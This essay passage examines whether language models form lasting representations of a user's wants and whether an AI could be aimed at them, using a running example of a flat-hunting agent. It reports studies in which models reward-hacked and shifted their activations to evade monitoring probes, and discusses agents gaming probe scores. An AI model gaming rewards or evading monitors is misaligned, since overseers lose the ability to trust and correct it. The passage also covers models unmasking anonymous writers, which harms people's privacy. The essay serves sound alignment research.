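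*Latent Personal Memory* (2026) trained a set of memory vectors for each of 20 users and found that each user's vectors formed a separate cluster. The clusters could also reflect topics, or the fact that each user's vectors were trained together. Training two sets per user, on separate halves of their history, would show whether the two sets resemble each other.

A vector that works may also not be one that the model would form by itself. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) made two vectors for each author of scientific abstracts. They calculated one from the difference between the author's abstracts and neutral versions, and a trained network predicted the other from the abstracts alone. A classifier attributed the resulting text to the right author 34.5% of the time with the calculated vectors and 35.0%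 with the predicted ones, yet the two kinds of vector were almost unrelated (cosine similarity of about -0.04). Both scores were only a little above the 31.0% that the classifier reached from content alone. Popp and colleagues did not measure whether vectors made from separate sets of one author's texts are more alike than vectors for different authors.

Online shops and streaming services have long kept a more established kind of persistent representation. A user embedding is a vector that summarises what a customer has bought or watched. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that such a vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few common patterns, for example

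customer's vector ≈ 0.7 × "dog lover" + 0.3 × "new parent"

The researchers recovered these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into a small number of learned directions. In a test on invented customers with 75 known patterns, it recovered most of the patterns. The company attaches each vector to an account, so it already knows which customer the vector describes. But the vector summarises behaviour, which may not show what the customer wants. Someone who buys dog food for a neighbour, for example, may not want a dog. The study also doesn't examine how each vector changes over time.

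### Recognising a writer

A model without notes or stored vectors may still recognise someone from a new piece of writing. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument) that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished text, including some from high school.

Newer models can identify many people from their anonymous writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. The model named the right reviewer 55% of the time, without web access or a list of candidates.

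Topic alone doesn't explain results like this. Claude Opus 5.5 named an author for 76% of 34 recent research papers when it had the full text, but for only 12% when it had just five keywords about the topic.

Whether a model recognizes a person depends on how much of their writing it has probably seen. Fable 5.2 rated its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3, given only their name. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

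Nadia has published very little, so the model probably has no stored information about her that her writing could retrieve. The model could infer again that she is a native Portuguese speaker, but it would infer the same about many other people. A well-known writer's name can retrieve stored information, but what the model has learned about the writer's wants may come from something they wrote ten years ago.

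### One person, two chats

No published study appears to have recovered the same internal representation of one person from separate chats. The closest evidence comes from the text of conversations. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 147 people who had each talked with an AI at least twice. They showed GPT-5.4 mini one conversation and asked which of four others came from the same person. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

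Mehri and colleagues then replaced each conversation with a short description of how the user behaved, such as how they phrase requests and react to answers. The descriptions came from a small model trained to write ones that helped a simulator imitate the user. Accuracy rose to 51%, or 75 people instead of 65.

Something about these people therefore carried over between chats. But the three wrong options came from random users, so GPT-5.4 mini could have succeeded partly by matching subjects or broad types of user. The researchers also didn't examine activations. And how someone phrases a request is different from what they want.

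### The same-person test

*Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an online proposal, suggests applying test-retest reliability to this question. Psychologists use it to check whether a questionnaire gives the same person similar results on different days. Researchers would break a model's activations into simpler features, compare those features across one author's texts on different topics, and keep the ones that stay constant.

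A suitable study of chatbot users would ask a few hundred people to have several conversations each, a week apart. Everyone would discuss the same topics, such as a budget, a holiday and a problem at work, so that the choice of topic couldn't identify anyone. The researchers would turn off memory features and remove account details. Desai and colleagues ran most of their tests outside chat apps to keep such information from the model, after a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when identifying the author of a text.

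The researchers would also match each participant with someone of similar age, background and writing style, then calculate

persistence = average similarity between one person's chats - average similarity between chats by two matched people

where the two chats in every comparison are on different topics. They should first subtract the average activation for each topic, along with whatever is common to all users. Most of the user vector that Holmov and colleagues found was the same for everyone, so without this step any two people would look alike.

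Suppose the average similarity between a model's representations of the user is 0.42 for two chats by the same person, 0.38 for chats by two matched people and 0.20 for chats by two random people. Persistence is then 0.04, the difference between the same person and matched people. A comparison with random people would give 0.22, because it would also count the 0.18 that comes from things similar people share.

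Writing style is difficult to remove completely. When Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite Reddit comments to disguise their authors, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. The baseline should therefore be an authorship classifier that reads only the text.

To connect the result to wants, researchers would ask participants before each chat what they want in several areas of life. The sample should include pairs of people who write alike but want different things, and pairs for whom the reverse is true. A representation of wants should group people who want the same things, even when they write very differently.

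This version of the test can detect only what each chat reveals. If Nadia's message on Thursday doesn't mention or hint at Lisbon, the model can't represent that wish. A cautious attitude to money might show in everything she writes, but a particular plan usually won't.

The researchers should therefore repeat the study with memory turned on. Two chats that contain the same note will have similar activations simply because they share it, so the researchers should also swap notes between participants. If Nadia's chats start to resemble those of the person whose note she received, the note causes the persistence. Rewording the note would then show whether the model represents its meaning or only its words.

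### When the person changes their mind

Suppose Nadia decides in April that she would rather stay where she is. A representation that still matched Monday's would score well on the same-person test but be wrong about what she wants now. Researchers should therefore measure persistence only between chats in which a person reported the same want. When a person changes their mind, the representation should move towards the new answer.

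Stored vectors involve a trade-off between stability and speed. Suppose the software updates Nadia's vector after every chat:

new vector = 0.9 × old vector + 0.1 × vector from the latest chat

The newer evidence outweighs the vector from before her decision only after seven chats, when the old vector's share of the total falls to 0.9^7 = 0.48. If the software used 0.5 for both weights, the stored vector would reflect her decision after one or two chats, but a single chat on a homesick evening would count as much as everything before it.

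Notes can avoid this problem if they record when the person said something. A note that says "In March, Nadia wanted to move to Lisbon" instead of "Nadia wants to move to Lisbon" remains true after she changes her mind. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) makes a related proposal to represent the user's changing state separately from long-term memory, but it puts goals in long-term memory even though they can change too.

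A user's most recent want is also not always the one that software should keep. Owen said that he was trying to stop gambling, and an hour later he asked for help with a bet. Software that keeps only his most recent want would replace his plan to stop with the request for help. If he made that request in a new chat with no memory, the model wouldn't have access to the plan. Dated notes of both would at least let the model ask whether he has changed his mind.

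## Could an AI be aimed at a person's wants through such a representation?

Suppose Nadia does move to Lisbon and asks an AI agent to find her a quiet, dry flat. The model behind the agent may represent what she wants and still choose flats on some other basis. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed finding such a representation inside an AI and making it the AI's goal. His proposal grew out of a puzzle about what people's wants refer to.

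### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world. Nadia's eyes receive only patterns of light, from which she infers walls, neighbours and damp. Her wants are about these inferred things, called latent variables, rather than the light.

She also wants the flat to be dry, which is different from believing that it is. Suppose a dry flat is worth 10 to her and a damp one 0, and she is 90% sure that a particular flat is dry. Her estimate of its value is

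0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

If the flat turns out to be damp, its actual value to her is 0. An agent that tries to raise her estimate could succeed by hiding the surveyor's report, but one that tries to raise the actual value has to find a dry flat.

To pursue the actual value, the agent needs something in its own model of the world that corresponds to "dry" in Nadia's model. That may be easy to find for damp, but some variables in people's models correspond to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, while an AI that uses a better model may have nothing in it that corresponds to what the person values. The pointers problem is to work out what a person's variables correspond to, in the world or in another model of it, and what makes a correspondence correct.

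Wentworth argues that collecting people's choices won't solve this. If an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, the person may not notice that one world contains a genocide. The AI may then learn only that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Ranking the AI's possible actions is no easier, because people would have to predict all the consequences. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal everything people want either, since they can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx similarly argues that an AI has to predict most of what people care about from the small part that their actions can show.

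### Directing search at a concept

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) sets out Wentworth's proposal. It assumes that training gives an AI an internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the AI develops a general-purpose search process, which can take any goal and look for actions that achieve it. Researchers would then

1. find the concept
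2. find the search process
3. set the concept as the goal of the search.

Wentworth argues that retargeting the search would remove the risk of training giving an AI a different goal from the intended one, because engineers would set the goal directly. They would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth expects they would probably need to compose it from the AI's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values". Wentworth also says the method doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Even so, it was still the plan in Wentworth's December 2025 update, *The Plan*.

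Many comments on the 2022 post question whether a trained AI would contain a search process that engineers could redirect. One commenter points to the chess engine Stockfish, which searches through possible moves but relies on specialised shortcuts to judge who is likely to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run but the shortcuts would be useless. Wentworth replies that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a rough guide to any destination. People also redirect their own searches all the time, as when an office manager switches from finding emergency housing to shipping books by Christmas.

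Language models provide only some of what the proposal needs. Gilg and colleagues could control which task Gemma chose by adding their preference vector, but removing the vector barely changed Gemma's choices. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved a coding model's next step from one program to another. Neither team found a general search process or gave a model a user's want as its goal.

### Do different learners form the same concepts?

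The proposal also depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of minds trained in the same environment will come to use similar concepts. Wentworth often illustrates it with a box of gas. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so after a short time only a few of the initial conditions still help to predict what the gas will do, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to use these quantities.

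*Natural Latents* (2025), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Roughly, you must be able to learn the same information from each of many separate parts of the world, and once you know it, those parts must give you no further information about each other. Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it with a thermometer in any corner, and once you know it, observing one corner gives you no further information about another. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this line of work for having too few examples worked out in such detail.

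Nadia's wants may or may not meet these conditions. Her flat searches, emails to Lisbon employers and Portuguese phrasebook would all reveal her wish to move, so different observers would probably form the same idea of it. A wish she mentioned once and never acted on leaves only one trace, and the conditions give no reason to expect observers to share a concept of it.

Experiments have mostly compared AI models with each other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024, holds that as models of different kinds become more capable, their representations become more alike. One test gives photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checks whether the same items are close together in both. For example, if two of the three photographs nearest to a beach scene in the vision model have captions among the three nearest to the beach scene's caption in the language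 model, the overlap is 2/3.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that large models can look alike by chance. Wider models score higher on some similarity measures even when they have nothing in common, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured this effect by shuffling which caption went with which photograph. After they corrected for it, the models still tended to place the same items near each other, but the growing similarity in the overall arrangement largely disappeared.

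*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that larger-scale structure also converges. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the first paper's large-scale measure mostly repeats information about which items are nearest neighbours. But they also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the choice of layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

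Agreement with people matters more for aiming an AI than agreement between models. Holmov and colleagues found that three models arranged users similarly, but similar models can share the same mistakes. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found such a mistake in how models represent "good". They wrote 68 sentences in which an action's morality was unrelated to the number of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from -10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop -3.77, and that of a grammatical sentence about paying for clean water 9.29.

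Several models that Cho and colleagues tested, both open and closed, rated an object as less valuable when it appeared next to a moral wrong, though the closed models didn't confuse morality with grammar. Reversing the moral direction in open models' activations made their ratings of grammar and price more accurate, so the confusion was inside the models and not only in the wording of their answers. An agent aimed at such a concept of value might undervalue a good flat because a crime happened on the same street. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pre-training leads models to separate moral concerns much as people do.

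Even a concept that matches people in general may not match Nadia. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 dilemmas and found that the values shown in their choices correlated at 0.99 or more between every pair of models. The models' choices also matched the average of 47 people almost perfectly, but those people differed considerably from each other. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that models cluster tightly, but outside the range of the human groups it examined. Both studies measured answers rather than activations. If the concepts behind the answers are equally uniform, an AI aimed at one of them would serve the wants of a typical person, or of no particular person.

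### When a search runs on a probe

Suppose these problems are solved well enough for engineers to train a probe that predicts, from the model's activations as it processes a listing, whether Nadia would like the flat. They test it on new listings, half of which suit her, and it is right 99% of the time about both suitable and unsuitable flats. The agent then searches 100,000 listings, of which only 100 suit her. The probe accepts 99 of these, along with 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 flats. The share of accepted flats that suit her is

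99 / (99 + 999) = 0.09

The probe is as accurate as before, but more than nine in ten of the flats it accepts are wrong.

Picking the highest score can be worse, because it favours flats unlike any that Nadia rated. Suppose she rated only flats within 2 km of a main road and preferred those further away. A probe that gives 2 points plus 3 for every kilometre fits her ratings perfectly:

| Flat | Distance from a main road | Probe's score | Nadia's rating out of 10 |
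| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above a bar | 0 km | 2 | 2 |
| On a side street | 1 km | 5 | 5 |
| By a park | 2 km | 8 | 8 |
| Ruined farmhouse | 30 km | 92 | 0 |

An agent that searches all of Portugal will choose the farmhouse. If it also writes the descriptions that the probe scores, it may not need to look for another flat, because adding the word "peaceful" could raise the score.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth points out that small errors don't cause this problem. If the score is within 1 point of Nadia's rating for every flat, it can overrate the top-scoring flat by at most 1 point and underrate her favourite by at most 1, so the top-scoring flat is at most 2 points worse than her favourite. The farmhouse is such a bad choice because its score is off by 92 points. Testing the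 score on ordinary listings can't rule out such errors, because those listings include no ruined farmhouses.

Training a model against a probe is also a kind of search, and it can change the activations the probe reads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes experiments that penalised models whenever a probe detected reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly). Most models learned to hack anyway. At first they used hacks the probe already missed, and later their activations shifted so that the probe stopped working.

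*Features as Rewards* (2026) had more success by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training could then change what the model wrote but not how the copy represented a given text. The model learned the intended behaviour, although the researchers think further optimisation might still teach it to fool the probe. Earlier results also varied with the set-up. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites some studies in which training against probes or lie detectors produced the intended behaviour and others in which models learned to evade them.

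Freezing the model would not help with the farmhouse, because the error comes from the probe. Engineers could limit the search to flats like those Nadia has rated, or ask her to rate some of the top-scoring flats and retrain the probe. Both make the agent safer, but limiting the search also rules out unusual flats that she would love.

### Wanting and approving

A probe can also track the wrong thing. Nadia usually approves of flats that meet her wants, so a model could represent either "this is what Nadia wants" or "Nadia will approve of this", and a probe trained on her ratings would work equally well with both. The two differ when Nadia is mistaken:

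| Flat | Does Nadia approve? | Does it meet her wants? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, and looks dry | Yes | Yes |
| Damp, under fresh paint | Yes | No |
| Dry, with an old stain | No | Yes |
| Damp, and looks damp | No | No |

Only the middle rows can distinguish the two, and they require cases in which the model has information that Nadia lacks. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, which rewards predicting approval more than working out what would suit someone. An agent aimed at approval would choose the freshly painted flat. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) warns that even a perfect model of human judgement has this weakness, because searching for options that look good to people differs from searching for options that are good.

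Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to recover what people want from approval that rests on false beliefs. Their main example is a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. The raters watched videos, and when the hand was only in front of the ball, some of them thought it had grasped it and approved. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball:

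feedback = sum over features of (how far the person believes it is present × how much they like it)

true value = sum over features of (how far it is really present × how much they like it)

If a grasp is worth 1, a rater who believes the misleading video shows a grasp gives feedback of 1 × 1 = 1, but the true value is 0 × 1 = 0 because no grasp happened. A system that treats this feedback as the true value learns to put the hand in front of the ball, while one that models the rater's belief can attribute the approval to grasping instead.

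Knowing people's beliefs is not always enough to show what they value. If the raters think that the hand lifts the ball whenever it grasps it, a feedback score of 1 could mean that they value only the grasp, only the lift, or both equally. A video in which the hand grasps the ball without lifting it would help to settle this. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs vary enough across what they see.

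Nobody can list all of a person's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to use a language model's activations in their place. In Nadia's case, one copy of the model would process only the photographs she saw, and engineers would train a linear probe on its activations to predict her ratings. They would then apply the same probe to a second copy that also processes the surveyor's report. If the method works, the probe will give the freshly painted flat a low score, even though Nadia rated it highly.

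The first copy has to believe roughly what Nadia believes. If it notices a faint water mark that she missed, the probe may wrongly learn that she likes damp. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model that imitates someone in its answers may not imitate them in its activations. They have not tested the proposal. An AI trained to maximise the resulting score could still exploit the probe's errors.

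### Asking instead

The agent could also show Nadia a few flats and let her correct it. This requires the model to understand her answers, but nobody has to find where it represents them. In research on assistance games, which Lang and Forré discuss as related work, an AI tries to help a person while learning from their actions what they want.

The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that Nadia wants a particular flat. Signing the lease is worth 10 if she does and -20 if she doesn't, and interrupting her costs 1:

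sign without asking = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-20) = -2

ask first = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 - 1 = 5

So the agent should ask. If it were 99% sure, signing without asking would be worth 9.7 and asking first 8.9, so it would sign. A wrongly confident agent will therefore skip the question when it most needs the answer. Engineers can require the agent to get permission for costly steps such as signing a lease, however confident it is.

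I think asking is the better default for decisions like Nadia's, because she can answer easily and her answer reflects what she wants rather than what a typical tenant wants. Asking works less well when an agent makes thousands of small decisions or when she can't judge the options. For example, she would approve the freshly painted flat if she didn't know about the surveyor's report. The agent could tell her about the report first, but it would have to recognise that damp matters to her, and choosing what to tell her lets it influence her answer. Assistance games have a similar weakness because they need a model of how people choose, and many assume that people choose optimally or nearly so.

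An agent could use an internal representation of a person's wants to ask questions more effectively, without making that representation its goal. The Harvard team's dashboard of users' traits could also show "wants to live near the centre", and Nadia could correct it before the agent starts searching. The agent could ask her a question whenever a probe's reading conflicts with her request or with the flat it is about to choose. If researchers could separate her wants from her likely approval, a large gap between the two would suggest that she lacks important information.

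These uses can tolerate a less accurate probe. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post makes a similar argument for schemes in which AIs debate each other, since a debater can get some evidence from even a weak tool for reading activations. If the probe wrongly indicates that Nadia wants to live near the centre, she spends a few seconds answering a question, whereas an agent that acts on the reading could cost her a year's rent. But if developers trained the agent to avoid triggering questions, they would again be optimising against the probe, and the questions might stop without the agent understanding her any better.
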